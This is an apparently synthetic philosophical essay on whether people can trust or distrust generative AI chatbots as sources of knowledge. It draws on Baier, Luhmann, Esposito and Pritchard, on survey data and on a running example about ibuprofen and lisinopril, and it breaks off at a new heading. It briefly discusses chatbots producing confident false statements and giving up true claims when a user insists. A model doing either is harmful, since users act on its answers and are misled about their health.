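# Trust and Distrust Toward Generative AI as a Source of Knowledge

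## What do trust, reliance and distrust mean when the source is a chatbot?

A generative AI system is a program that produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns it learned in training, and a chatbot is one that converses. Many people now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude factual questions, and they often act on the answers. Philosophers, sociologists and psychologists had studied trust in people, institutions and machines for decades before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Researchers still dispute how much of that work applies to a program that writes fluent prose and is sometimes wrong. Some of the dispute is about terminology, since "trust" often means something different in an opinion poll than in a philosophy journal.

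Suppose a woman who takes lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, has back pain and asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen. The answer is that ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective and strain the kidneys, especially with regular use, and that paracetamol is usually safer. She takes paracetamol instead.

She has relied on the chatbot, because she let its answer determine what she swallowed. Reliance is acting on the supposition that something will perform as needed, whatever one feels about it. She may feel comfortable, or she may be uneasy and have no open pharmacy within reach. People rely in this sense on bridges, timetables and colleagues they dislike. Trust is reliance plus something more, and accounts differ on what that is.

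### Disappointment and betrayal

The philosopher Annette Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, distinguished trust from reliance by what happens when things go wrong, and this is still the usual way to tell them apart. Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours could use him as a clock. Had he slept in one morning, Baier remarks, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, because they had relied on his habits regardless of his attitude to them. Someone who trusts relies on another's goodwill, and so can be betrayed as well as disappointed.

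Suppose the answer about ibuprofen was wrong and the woman ends up in hospital. She could reasonably resent a pharmacist who carelessly told her the same thing. Could she reasonably resent the chatbot? The fact that people sometimes feel betrayed by machines doesn't settle this, since people also get angry at printers. Baier's test is most useful for asking whether her complaint has a proper target. If the only fitting response is annoyance and a decision to use something better next time, she only relied on the chatbot. Her resentment might also be directed at the company that sold the program, whose staff arguably owed her some care. Not everyone accepts the test in this form. Katherine Hawley bases trust on commitment rather than goodwill, and on another view trust is mainly a matter of having stopped questioning something, so a climber can trust a rope.

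Trust also has three terms. "She trusts the chatbot" is short for a claim such as "she trusts the chatbot to tell her which painkillers are safe with lisinopril". Baier wrote of trusting someone with a thing one values, but the more common formula is that A trusts B to do X, or to tell A about X. When people leave out the third term, they often disagree about trust in AI while thinking of different tasks, such as spelling and chemotherapy.

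When X is telling the truth about some matter, the trust is epistemic trust, which means trust in someone or something as a source of information. It goes with testimony, the philosophers' word for telling as a source of belief. In testimony, someone says that something is so, and the hearer believes it on their word. The woman's belief that ibuprofen would work against her tablets depends entirely on the source if she holds it only because she read it in the chatbot's answer. If she knows some physiology and can see for herself why it would, she has partly reasoned her way to the belief.

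Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in B that make it appropriate to trust B for purpose X, whether or not anyone does. In a pharmacist, these would include knowing about drugs and saying what she believes. Trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other, as with an accurate handbook that nobody opens or a charming fraud whom people believe. A poll of how many people trust chatbots is therefore not evidence of how accurate chatbots are.

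### Distrust is more than a lack of trust

Roy Lewicki, Daniel McAllister and Robert Bies (1998) argued in *Trust and Distrust* that trust and distrust are two separate scales, not opposite ends of one. They defined trust as a confident positive expectation about another's conduct and distrust as a confident negative one, and held that a person can be low on both or high on both. Most of us are low on both toward a stranger, and we may be high on both toward a colleague whose technical judgement is excellent but whose expense claims need checking.

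Say the woman has a brother who has never opened a chatbot and reads the leaflet in the box instead. He does not rely on chatbots, and nothing follows about whether he distrusts them. There seem to be many like him. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, between 17 and 23 February. About half never use a chatbot, and six in ten of those gave lack of interest as a major reason, ahead of worries about data privacy and accuracy. (Respondents rated five possible reasons, so one person could be both bored and suspicious. The six in ten are not all free of distrust.)

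A person can also trust a chatbot in one respect and distrust it in another. The woman may accept what the chatbot tells her about painkillers and still be reluctant to type in her full medical history. In Pew's survey, roughly seven in ten adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure and about half used chatbots, so at least about a fifth of adults must have done both. Adults under 30 similarly stand out for using AI, yet they were more likely than older adults to expect it to harm society and themselves.

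Reports of such surveys tend to blur the distinction between distrust and a lack of trust. The Next Web summarised the same Pew findings as showing that 67% of Americans "distrust" government regulation and 59% "distrust" companies. But Gottfried and colleagues had measured confidence. They found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten were not confident that US companies would develop and use it responsibly. Some of those people no doubt expect bad conduct, but others may lack trust without expecting anything in particular.

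### How a language model produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, which processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next in the conversation, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer ends. Developers shape these probabilities by training the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, then training it further toward the kinds of answer that human or automated raters prefer. The model does not look up facts in this process, but much of what it generates about pharmacology is still correct, because accurate text about common drugs is plentiful and learning its regularities helps the model predict it. A hallucination is a fluent, specific statement that is false or baseless, such as a dose that no authority recommends or an article that nobody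 wrote, and its tone is the same as that of the rest of the answer. With search and tool use, the system queries a search engine or drug database and adds the results to the text from which the model continues. This makes answers more current and gives the reader links to open. However, the model still generates the answer by prediction, and it can draw on a poor page, garble a good one, or attach a link to a page that does not support the claim.

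### How many people ask, and how many say they trust

Pew's "about half" is 49%, according to The Next Web, up from roughly a third in 2024. About four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information, and a quarter or fewer mention medical advice, the use in the example above. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* notes that the question changed between the two surveys. In 2026 Pew asked whether people "ever use" chatbots, while in 2024 it asked whether they had "ever used" one, and asked only those who had heard at least a little about them. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up could say yes to the old question and no to the new one, so the change in wording probably did not cause the rise, but it makes the size of the rise uncertain.

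People also do not always intend to rely on generated text. Six in ten American adults say they read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, and another one in ten are not sure whether they have.

The fullest recent figures on trust concern news and come from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. Its *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the yearly Digital News Report, reports that 20% of the public trust news from AI chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news is 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. Only about one person in ten gets news from a chatbot in a given week, so the 20% mainly reflects the opinion of people who do not get their news this way.

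Later in the year the Reuters Institute ran a second survey, in nine countries from Argentina to the United States, for its *Generative AI and News Report 2026*. YouGov questioned 18,921 people between 14 August and 28 September, according to a Portuguese press report, ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026). Trust among users looks far higher in this survey. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 75% of those who had used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers, as did 76% of those who had used it for advice and 72% of those who had used it for news. Only small minorities expressed distrust, and many people in the wider public held no clear view.

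The surveys that found 72% and 44% covered different countries and asked different questions. The first asked about answers people had received themselves, the second about news from chatbots in general. People often think better of their own doctor than of doctors in general, and something similar may be true here. I would not read the gap as a rise in trust over a few months.

The Institute's two publications also differ on whether trust explains use. In the Digital News Report chapter, markets with more trust in chatbots for news show more use of them, and individuals who trust them are several times more likely to use them. The Reuters Institute infers that trust plays an important part in the choice. Simon concludes from the later survey that trust is not the main reason for use. Asked why they use AI, 64% cited faster and easier answers, 56% cited the back-and-forth of conversation,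 and 21% said they got more reliable information than elsewhere. Both conclusions could be right if trust works as a threshold, so that people avoid sources they think worthless and choose the quickest of those they think good enough. Use could also increase trust, and a survey taken at one moment cannot show which leads to the other.

Across 27 markets, 4% of respondents say they always or often click through from AI chatbots to the underlying news sources, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. Only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, however, so roughly four in nine of those users say they click through always or often. If people describe their own habits correctly, which the Reuters Institute doubts, chatbot users are much more careful than the 4% suggests. Chatbot users were also more likely than users of search or social media to say that they clicked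 to verify the news or to learn more about the source.

Estimates differ even on how many people get news from chatbots. Press Gazette's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* reports that 21% of the 5,397 UK adults interviewed by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had used AI for news in the past month. The Digital News Report gives a figure of 4% for the UK.

| Country | Survey, 2026 | Period | Share using AI for news |
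|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Digital News Report, in Press Gazette | weekly | 4% |
| UK | Ofcom, in Press Gazette | past month | 21% |
| US | Digital News Report, in Press Gazette | weekly | 6% |
| US | Generative AI and News Report, in ECO | past week | 12% |
| US | Pew, in Gottfried and colleagues | none given | 13% |

Monthly figures would normally be higher than weekly ones, but even the two American weekly figures differ by a factor of two, though they come from the same institute in the same year. Growth between the surveys may explain part of that difference. Trends within a single series, where the question stays the same, are more reliable than any comparison across rows.

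### What people give as their grounds

Polls show how many people trust generative AI, but seldom why. For *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) looked for reasons in 230,576 posts about generative AI from 39 Reddit communities, written between November 2022 and June 2025. Five paid annotators read each of 2,690 posts and marked whether it expressed trust, distrust, both or neither, and on what grounds. The researchers kept the 2,227 posts on which at least three annotators agreed, tested a range of language models against those labels, and used the best performer, GPT-5.1, to label the full collection. The model classified 31% of posts as expressing trust, 26% distrust, 41% neither and 1% both.

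The narrow lead of trust over distrust is shaky, because distrust leads by 979 to 812 in the posts that people labelled by hand. The 1% figure for posts expressing both is almost certainly too low, since the model found only 15% of the test posts that humans had marked that way. This undercount matters if Lewicki and his co-authors are right that people commonly feel trust and distrust at the same time.

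Competence, meaning that the system does the job, appears as a reason in about 95% of the posts that express trust, followed by familiarity and reliability. Benevolence, the belief that the system acts with good intentions, appears in about 29%. That figure may be too high, since more than half of the annotators agreed on benevolence in only 61 of the more than 800 hand-labelled posts that expressed trust. Among posts that express distrust, unreliability appears in about 88%, incompetence in about two thirds, and malevolence in about 16%. Most posts of both kinds are based on the writer's own experience with the systems.

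By Baier's test, much of this is about reliance. One of the sample posts under distrust complains that GPT-4 has become slow and returns errors, much as someone might complain about a train service. A smaller number of posts do sound like grievances, but the coding makes them hard to identify because the deception category covers both perceived dishonesty and hallucinations, such as an invented citation. Pessianzadeh and colleagues also warn that Reddit's users are younger and more engaged with technology than the public, that the study covered only English posts, and that their models were poor at detecting abstract grounds such as integrity and transparency.

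Users cite companies as a reason more often in posts expressing distrust than in posts expressing trust. People rarely need to ask who made the system until they have a grievance and look for somebody who could have let them down.

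## How does trust simplify life, on Luhmann's account, and does a chatbot fit it?

For the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998), trust is useful mostly because it spares people from having to ask such questions. He wanted to know what trust does for people who cannot check everything, whereas Baier wanted to know what sets it apart from reliance. He published a short book, *Vertrauen*, in 1968 and enlarged it in 1973, and an English translation followed in 1979. Christian Morgner and Michael King, who edited the revised translation, Luhmann's *Trust and Power* (2017), warn readers not to expect the usual empirical methods or explanations that a study could test. Luhmann describes processes, in a vocabulary he largely invented.

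### More futures than anyone can weigh

Luhmann begins the book by writing that a person without any trust, in the broad sense of confidence in one's expectations, could not get out of bed. Anything might happen, so they would not know what to fear. They could not even be usefully suspicious, because precautions also depend on trust, as when someone who bolts the door against burglars relies on the bolt.

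The world holds more possibilities than can ever come true, and more than any living thing can respond to. Luhmann calls this problem complexity. Humans have the added burden of being aware of it. They know they must decide despite their ignorance, and they live among other people who also perceive the world and make decisions.

Most of the excess lies in the future. A person who tried to weigh every possible outcome of taking a painkiller could not decide in time to relieve the pain. Trust lets people, in Luhmann's words, "prune the future so as to measure up to the present". He calls this pruning the reduction of complexity, and it happens only in the truster's deliberations. When the woman with the bad back stops considering that the answer about ibuprofen might be wrong, the answer is no less likely to be wrong. Cuenu Cabezas and Bravo Copete (2026) similarly argue in *Descomplejizar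 el mundo social* that trust eases complexity but does not remove it.

Luhmann describes trust as a risky advance. The truster acts first and finds out afterwards whether the other party was reliable. They never know enough about the other party to be certain, and if they did, they would be calculating and would not need trust. Esposito (2024), in *The Dilemma of Trust in the Risk Society*, takes up the earlier sociologist Georg Simmel's idea that trust mixes knowing and not knowing. People who trust know enough to leave the rest unexamined, which she calls "controlled indifference". They leave the facts to someone else but monitor their own trust, and they can withdraw it if things go badly. Unlike people who hope, they allow for the possibility of regret.

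Trust gives people more options. A patient who trusts pharmacists can take drugs whose chemistry she will never understand. If she trusted only what she had worked out for herself, she would have very few drugs to choose from. Esposito extends this to whole societies, which she thinks are more open and varied where people can trust.

### Confidence, and trust that one may regret

In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, first published in 1988, Luhmann (2000) split the everyday idea of trust into attitudes with different consequences. Familiarity is what people take for granted about the world, and nobody can trust anyone without some of it. Confidence is expecting something without considering an alternative, as when people go for a Sunday walk expecting that no car will leave the road and hit them. Trust requires a choice that one might regret. People can choose whether to buy a particular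 used car or leave the flat to a particular babysitter, and if they do, they take a risk for some advantage.

Luhmann calls a possible harm a risk if it would follow from one's own decision and a danger if it would happen regardless, however probable it is. People blame something outside themselves when a danger comes true, but think they should have chosen differently when a risk does. Luhmann adds that trust is involved only if the possible damage exceeds the advantage, since otherwise a sensible person would go ahead simply by weighing the two.

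The woman's question about ibuprofen passes these tests. She could have waited and rung a pharmacist in the morning. The chatbot saved her a bad night, but a wrong answer could have damaged her kidneys, and she would then have regretted not waiting. Many people who glance at the AI summary above their search results presumably never decided to consult an AI, so they have at most confidence in it, rather than trust.

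Confidence and trust differ in how people see their situation, so either can turn into the other. Luhmann's example is a visit to the doctor, which a patient may see as unavoidable confidence in the medical system or as a risky choice. He says trust can become routine and still be trust, as long as the person remains aware of the alternatives. Someone who weighed the chatbot against the pharmacist in the first week, but by the third month asks it everything without considering the pharmacist, has probably moved from trust to confidence, whereas an employee whose firm has replaced its help desk with a chatbot never had the choice.

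People who lack confidence in a system feel alienated and complain, but they usually carry on because they can't leave the economy or the law. A lack of trust makes people do less. They see the doctor too late, or they keep their money out of industry, like the wealthy Brazilians in Luhmann's example who invest in superfluous apartment buildings for other wealthy Brazilians. Over time, a lack of either confidence or trust can reduce the other.

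### Persons and systems

Luhmann's 1968 book has separate chapters on personal trust and system trust. Personal trust concerns what another person will do with their freedom. Parents trust that a babysitter won't spend the evening on the phone, though she could. System trust is trust that an impersonal system, such as money or science, will work. A shopkeeper can accept a banknote without judging the customer's character because he expects the next person to accept it from him. By 1988 Luhmann had changed his terms and wrote that taking part in the economy or politics requires confidence but not trust, though "system trust" has remained a common label. *Trust in the face of uncertainty* draws on Luhmann to distinguish trust between persons, which concerns the other's agency, from trust in systems, which concerns performance and reliability.

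Luhmann suggests that people have needed more of this impersonal trust since the invention of printing, because printed books store a huge amount of knowledge that others know and use but any one reader will remain unfamiliar with. System trust is not simply naive, because for Luhmann it includes trust that the system's internal controls work. Hardly anyone can check a currency or a clinical trial, so bank supervisors and scientific referees do it on everyone's behalf.

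### Whom does the woman trust?

A user who accepts a chatbot's statement that paracetamol is the safer choice may be trusting the model that generated it, the company that built the model, or the pharmacologists, regulators and journalists whose writing was used to train the model. She cannot be trusting the statement itself, which may be false but has no relationship with her and so cannot let her down.

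Personal trust, on Luhmann's account, supposes that the other party could have acted otherwise. A model meets that condition only in the thin sense that a die could have landed on another face. Most chatbots select each token partly by chance, so the woman might ask the same question ten times and get nine answers that recommend paracetamol and one that does not. An article in The Hedgehog Review (2001) comes close to treating such unpredictability as enough for trust, which it describes as what people need when they cannot predict what another will do, as with strangers. But dice are also unpredictable, and they cannot respond to being trusted. The babysitter can take account of the parents' trust and honour or abuse it, and nothing of that kind happens when the model's tenth answer comes out wrong.

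However, Luhmann himself says that the difference between confidence and trust depends on perception and attribution. If the woman thinks the chatbot weighs her question and could have dismissed her, a sociologist can describe her attitude as personal trust without deciding whether she is right about the chatbot. Philosophers still dispute whether an artefact can be a proper object of trust. But Luhmann's theory concerns what trusting does for the truster, and at least until the side effects set in, misplaced trust simplifies her evening as much as well-placed trust would.

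The company behind the chatbot fits Luhmann's account better. Its staff could have trained the model differently, tested it on more drug interactions or held it back, and they know that people will act on the answers. Few users think of them when typing a question, though, and many Americans lack confidence in AI companies. Luhmann would not have been surprised that people with such doubts use the product and like it. He noted from the empirical studies of his day that people can think poorly of bureaucracy or international corporations and still have good experiences in individual cases, such as good service at their own bank. Low confidence in AI companies and users' high trust in AI's answers look like the same split, although different surveys measured the two attitudes in different populations.

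That leaves the system of science and media behind the answer, which probably accounts for most of its accuracy. The woman has good grounds for confidence in pharmacology, but she lacks the usual link between pharmacology and her source. A pharmacist has passed examinations, a licensing body can strike him off, and colleagues overhear some of what he tells customers. Referees and regulators checked some of the texts that shaped the model's probabilities, but not the sentence on her screen. Quite possibly nobody had written that exact sentence before, and nobody but her will read it. So the internal controls that make system trust reasonable don't cover the answer she reads. A link to a drug regulator's page makes up for this if she opens it and the page supports the answer. The company's own tests partly make up for it in a general way.

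Trust is also harder to take back from a chatbot than from a babysitter. People watch for what Luhmann calls symbolic events, such as the news that a scientist has falsified data, and a single one can suddenly destroy trust. A chatbot's mistakes often produce no such event. If ibuprofen raises the woman's blood pressure for a month, she may never connect this with the chatbot's answer, which read as smoothly as a correct one. Her indifference is then less controlled than Esposito's phrase suggests.

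### Communication without understanding

In *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, Esposito uses another part of Luhmann's theory, his concept of communication, to explain what happens in a conversation with a language model if the model is not someone who tells the user things. Communication is usually understood as a sender having a thought and the receiver ending up with at least part of it. A language model could not take part in this kind of communication because, in Esposito's view, it understands nothing of the content it processes. Luhmann's concept does not require a shared thought. Esposito's article, for example, communicates successfully if readers use her words to form their own thoughts, which will differ from hers. By this standard, an algorithm can take part as long as it contributes text from which people can produce information that is relevant to them.

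Esposito argues that programs became good at this when programmers stopped trying to imitate human intelligence. Translation software improved once its makers stopped teaching it grammar and had it look for patterns in vast amounts of multilingual text. It now translates from Chinese, although neither the software nor its programmers know the language. People still supply the intelligence by writing the training texts, tuning the system and giving it feedback. But the system produces an answer tailored to the question, often in words that no one had put together before, and Esposito concludes that the user communicates with the algorithm itself and not with the people who wrote the sources.

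Tea leaves can also prompt people to form thoughts of their own, but a chatbot's answer is tailored to the question. The woman mentioned lisinopril, and the answer dealt with it. Whether language models understand anything at all is debatable, but Esposito's argument holds either way, because on her account communication doesn't require shared understanding.

The article is not about trust, and taking part in communication does not make something trustworthy, since people also communicate with liars. If Esposito is right, though, the woman produced the information about ibuprofen herself from text that nobody had vouched for, and she trusted that such text is usually good material. Esposito thinks the practical difficulty is control, because people often cannot follow how the algorithms work, and the results carry over the biases of programmers and data.

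Combining this view of communication with the theory of trust takes some work, because Luhmann developed his mature theory of communication after his book on trust. His editors report in *Trust and Power* that he never revised his idea of trust to match. *Trust and society* attributes this to the difficulty of applying the revised theory to trust, not to trust becoming less important.

### Distrust as the other way to simplify

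Luhmann's method was to start from a problem and ask what different things might solve it. Two things that solve the same problem, such as a lock and a watchman, are functional equivalents. Distrust is a functional equivalent of trust because it also lets a person stop weighing possibilities and act. The distruster expects the worst and treats the other party as a threat to fight, build up reserves against or avoid. Esposito points out that this brings some relief, since the distruster has few things left to consider.

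The relief that distrust brings takes effort to maintain, because a distrustful person has to stay on guard and needs more information than a trusting person while accepting less of it. In Luhmann's phrase, as Esposito translates it, such people "become more dependent on less information". Suppose the woman distrusts chatbots on principle. With the pharmacy shut, she relies on her sister's opinion or on what she took last time, and if that was ibuprofen, she is worse off than if she had asked a chatbot. For Esposito, anyone who avoids one risk takes on another, as people do when they refuse a vaccination for fear of side effects.

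Distrust also tends to confirm itself. Between people, this happens partly because a colleague who notices that someone is checking up on him becomes guarded, which looks suspicious. Distrust can't make a chatbot guarded in this way, but a user who has given up on chatbots never sees the answers they would have got right, and a user who expects errors can mistake a simplification for one.

Organisations can contain this, on Luhmann's account, by making distrust somebody's job. An auditor who counts the cash is doing their job, so the cashier need not take it as an insult, and everyone else can then trust. Luhmann thought that the more trust a complex system needs, the more distrust it must build in, such as through supervision. A hospital could have one pharmacist check a sample of the chatbot answers that staff receive, so that nurses don't have to suspect every answer. Audits and disclosure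 rules for AI companies apply the same idea on a larger scale.

Many people settle somewhere between trust and distrust. Esposito's 2024 article comments on work by the sociologists Gil Eyal, Larry Au and Cristian Capotescu, who study how people make their trust defensible in practice. They observe, for example, that the public does not trust doctors but does trust "my doctor". Esposito traces such arrangements to the spread of risk. In more and more matters, people know that they must decide without the information they need and may regret their choice, so they have to trust experts and technologies but cannot quite bring themselves to do it. She calls this distrustful trust, and she doubts that openness resolves it, because with each new fact people see another thing that could go wrong. If she is right, a company that publishes more about its model's failures may lose its users' trust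 even if the model has not become worse.

She also reports that people accept harm from their own risky decisions far more readily than harm from someone else's, as when a driver feels fine at a speed that alarms the passenger. If so, people should accept harm from a chatbot they chose to consult more readily than harm from an AI summary that a search engine showed them. This is a guess that a study could test.

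### Mistrust as work

The social anthropologist Florian Mühlfried (2019) thinks that scholars of trust have underrated mistrust. (The word translates *Misstrauen*, which is also Luhmann's term for distrust.) He describes mistrust as a form of labour. People who merely lack trust tend to be anxious or indifferent, and do nothing. People who mistrust allow for failure, so they consider other courses of action and take precautions. He finds the same attitude in the US Constitution's limits on government, in the separation of powers and in a free press. This kind of mistrust engages with complexity through doubt and scrutiny, whereas Luhmann's distruster reduces it.

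His best example involves a computer. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, in a bunker near Moscow, the Soviet early-warning system reported a missile on its way from Montana, and soon afterwards four more. Military protocol gave the Soviet leadership 28 minutes to decide on a counterstrike. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, did not pass on the alarm. He later explained that he distrusted both computers and a military system prepared to extinguish life on earth. He looked for other evidence and saw no missiles on the satellite images. The light at that hour might have hidden them, so he waited to see whether any would appear on Soviet radar, and none did.

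This is a single case that ended well, and Mühlfried takes Petrov's reasons from a documentary made three decades later. If an officer had doubted a genuine alarm in the same way, his leaders would have had almost no time to respond. Still, the case clearly shows someone whose distrust led him to seek more information.

Mühlfried disagrees with Luhmann less than he seems to. He borrows Luhmann's idea that distrust shows in defensive measures, and he grants that mistrust can take people over until they see only what confirms it, which he calls compulsive complexity reduction. In a 2019 interview with David Leupold, he gave the example of young men from the Caucasus who joined the jihadist group ISIS. They broke off relations with the world they mistrusted, and within the group any sign of mistrust could bring severe punishment. They rejected almost everyone and trusted a few people absolutely,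 which made them very nearly more dependent on less information.

So distrust does not always narrow what people take in. Whether it does depends on what other information the distrustful person has and how much time there is. Petrov had satellite images and radar. Luhmann's point about effort fits the case better, since Petrov's doubt used up most of the minutes in which anyone could have acted. Luhmann's claim that distrust needs trust somewhere else also holds, because Petrov was ready to believe the radar, which is also a machine.

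A follower of Luhmann could add that scrutiny only postpones trust. *Why We Need a History of Trust* describes how people making ordinary decisions gather information up to a point, then have to stop and act on what they know and feel. Luhmann cautioned that a conceptual distinction is not yet an empirical theory, and only experiments can show whether people who doubt a chatbot read further or switch it off. But even those who read further have to stop somewhere. If the woman doubts the answer about ibuprofen and opens the drug regulator's page, she will probably stop there, because she has confidence in the regulator.

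## Can a generative AI system be trusted or distrusted, or only relied on?

Many philosophers would say that the woman can trust the people who work for the drug regulator but can only rely on the chatbot. On their view, to speak of trusting a chatbot is a category mistake. It treats a thing as belonging to a kind it doesn't belong to, as a child does who asks what colour Tuesday is. The argument has three premises:

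1. To trust someone is to rely on them and also to expect goodwill from them, or to take them to have a commitment.
2. This attitude only fits things that can have goodwill or commitments.
3. A chatbot can have neither.

If all three are true, she can rely on a chatbot, but she is confused if she trusts it. The argument concerns what kind of thing a chatbot is, so it would still apply if chatbots gave better advice about painkillers than pharmacists do.

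### Goodwill, commitment and leftover lunch

The first premise comes in two main versions. Baier's version requires goodwill, and Karen Jones developed it into the view that trust is centrally optimism about the other person's goodwill. Katherine Hawley left motives out and required a commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates her view with someone who regularly brings too much lunch to work. A colleague who counts on the leftovers is relying on this person, but has no right to feel let down when there are none, because nobody made a commitment to feed him. Hawley's version fits professionals better. A customer can trust a pharmacist to check her tablets for interactions even if he dislikes her, because he took on that responsibility with the job.

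Everyday speech seems to count against the second premise. Viehoff (2023) notes in *Making Trust Safe for AI?* that people readily talk of trusting Google Maps to find the fastest route, or of not trusting a robot vacuum to clean the flat properly. Defenders of the premise say that the speaker either knows the vacuum has no motives and is using a metaphor, or is anthropomorphising it (crediting it with human capacities it lacks).

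The third premise seems true of vacuum cleaners, but less clearly true of a chatbot trained to be helpful. Some philosophers add that trusting people can move them to do what they are trusted to do, while trusting an artefact can't have that effect. Yet if the woman types that she is about to take a tablet because of the model's answer, the model may well reply more carefully, because her message is part of the text it continues. One objection is that a tester who typed the same words but took nothing would get the same reply. But a pharmacist whom the tester deceived over the phone would also answer the same way. If there is a difference, it is that the woman's safety matters to the pharmacist, and we can't tell from behaviour alone whether anything matters to a model.

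### Freiman on "trustworthy AI"

The argument that AI cannot be trusted or distrusted, only relied on, became prominent when governments began to write about "trustworthy AI". The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the European Commission's expert group that published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019. He then called the guidelines' central idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) traces this objection to three ideas in the older literature. Baier held that trust can be betrayed, Russell Hardin held that whoever trusts others risks their abusing their discretion, and Jones held that people therefore cannot trust machinery.

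Freiman also worries that people who call a system trustworthy may start to treat it as a moral agent. They would then blame the system, which cannot be held responsible, while those who design, audit and maintain it escape scrutiny. Freiman offers no measurements to support this prediction. Drivers have long talked about trusting their cars and still held manufacturers responsible, so the word alone probably does little harm. But chatbots, unlike cars, can apologise when they fail, and this may lead people to shift more of the blame onto them.

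People who speak of trusting AI are not making the mistake if they mean only that it performs reliably. Mark Ryan, whose analysis Freiman reviews, distinguishes accounts of trust based on goodwill, normative commitment and rational calculation. A machine can satisfy the last, which requires only an estimate of how it will perform, but Ryan thinks that this "should not be called trust at all". According to *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025), the technical disciplines commonly use "trust" in this sense, to mean that tests show a system reliably does what its designers built it for.

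Ryan wants people to say "reliable AI" instead of "trustworthy AI". Freiman expects this to fail because "trustworthy AI" is already widely used, and thinks correcting people would mostly waste effort. Other critics dispute the premise that AI can only be relied on, not trusted, and cite trust in guide dogs, institutions and artificial limbs. The guide dog is perhaps the best example, since its owner seems to trust it in a fuller sense than she trusts a white cane. But a dog can care about its owner, so someone who thinks trust requires goodwill can accept that dogs can be trusted and still exclude software.

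### Pritchard's informant

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, avoids having to choose between goodwill and commitment. He proposes that, whatever else trust involves, a trustworthy human informant must present information they believe to be true. A liar fails this condition even if he is so misinformed that his lies turn out to be accurate.

Pritchard's main example is a creationist schoolteacher, borrowed from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who used the case to make a different point. The teacher teaches evolution because it is her job, and teaches it very well, but tells no one that she believes none of it. Whether she is lying is debatable, since a teacher's professional statements may not express her own beliefs. Pritchard accepts that her pupils can and should rely on her lessons. He then imagines a pupil who rejected a creationist upbringing because of those lessons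 and later finds out what the teacher believed. Pritchard thinks the pupil would feel betrayed, and concludes that the teacher was reliable but not trustworthy.

Like the teacher, a chatbot passes on what experts think without believing it. But the teacher has her own beliefs about evolution and presents other people's instead. On Pritchard's view, a generative AI system has no beliefs to present or withhold, because it mimics human reasoning without understanding the language it produces. The kind of trust people have in one another therefore does not apply to it, and in this respect it is more like a thermometer than a liar. People who trust it in that way are under what computer scientists call the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot whose replies led users to credit it with understanding. Pritchard allows that it makes sense to trust objects, as a skydiver trusts a parachute, but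 argues separately that chatbots are too prone to a particular kind of error to deserve even that trust.

Whether the pupil's complaint is justified may depend on what she trusted the teacher to do. The teacher did explain what biologists have established, but she didn't share her own convictions about the history of life. Similarly, a hospital patient trusts an interpreter to translate the doctor's words faithfully and would hardly care whether the interpreter privately thinks the doctor is wrong. Pritchard could answer that the informant here is the doctor, who does have to believe what she says. But then a user might regard the chatbot as an interpreter of the medical literature, and the belief condition would no longer rule out trusting it. Hawley's condition still would, because the interpreter has committed to translating accurately, whereas the chatbot has made no commitment.

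An article in The Conversation bases its argument on responsibility rather than belief. It draws on the assurance theory of testimony, which holds that a speaker who tells someone it is raining also gives a kind of guarantee. If the speaker was only guessing, the guarantee was empty, and the hearer's trust has been let down even if the guess was right. On this view, ChatGPT offers no guarantee because it cannot take responsibility for a statement. The article opens with a sentence about ChatGPT, and its writer later reveals that ChatGPT wrote the sentence and then vouches for it. The wording stays the same, but readers have a person to blame if the sentence is false only once the writer has vouched for it.

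### Do language models believe anything?

Pritchard says there is a general consensus that generative AI lacks understanding, though he notes some dissent. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, also hold that current models have no minds. They grant that words like "believes" and "knows" are natural and helpful for describing what a chatbot does, but warn against taking those words too seriously.

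Some philosophers, including Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, have defended the view that systems such as ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and intentions. Whether they do depends largely on what a belief is. On Daniel Dennett's approach, something has beliefs if treating it as a believer is a dependable way to predict its behaviour. By that standard, the chatbot would believe that ibuprofen interferes with lisinopril if it conveyed this however the woman phrased her question, warned her unprompted when she mentioned both drugs, and left ibuprofen off a packing list for her holiday. If one answer in ten contradicted this, the case would be weaker, though people's beliefs aren't perfectly steady either. Consistent answers won't persuade someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness, or contact with the world beyond text.

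Pritchard's evidence is suggestive at best. He points out that chatbots usually withdraw a false statement as soon as a user challenges it, and infers that they never cared whether it was true. But people who care about the truth also withdraw false statements. A better test is whether a chatbot gives up true statements just as readily only because a user insists. If it does, it's hard to say that it believed either version. He also notes that changes to an image that are too small for people to see can ruin a system's description of it. The study he cites dates from 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and shows that the system processes images differently from people. It could do so and still have beliefs.

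Even if language models have beliefs, that removes only Pritchard's objection. A customer who overhears two pharmacists talking about lisinopril hears what they sincerely believe, but they have made no commitment to her and may not know she is there. She can rely on what she overheard, but if they had been joking, she would have no grounds to feel betrayed. A chatbot with beliefs would be in the pharmacists' position. To be trusted in Hawley's sense, it would also need to be able to take on commitments.

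### The same argument rules out distrust

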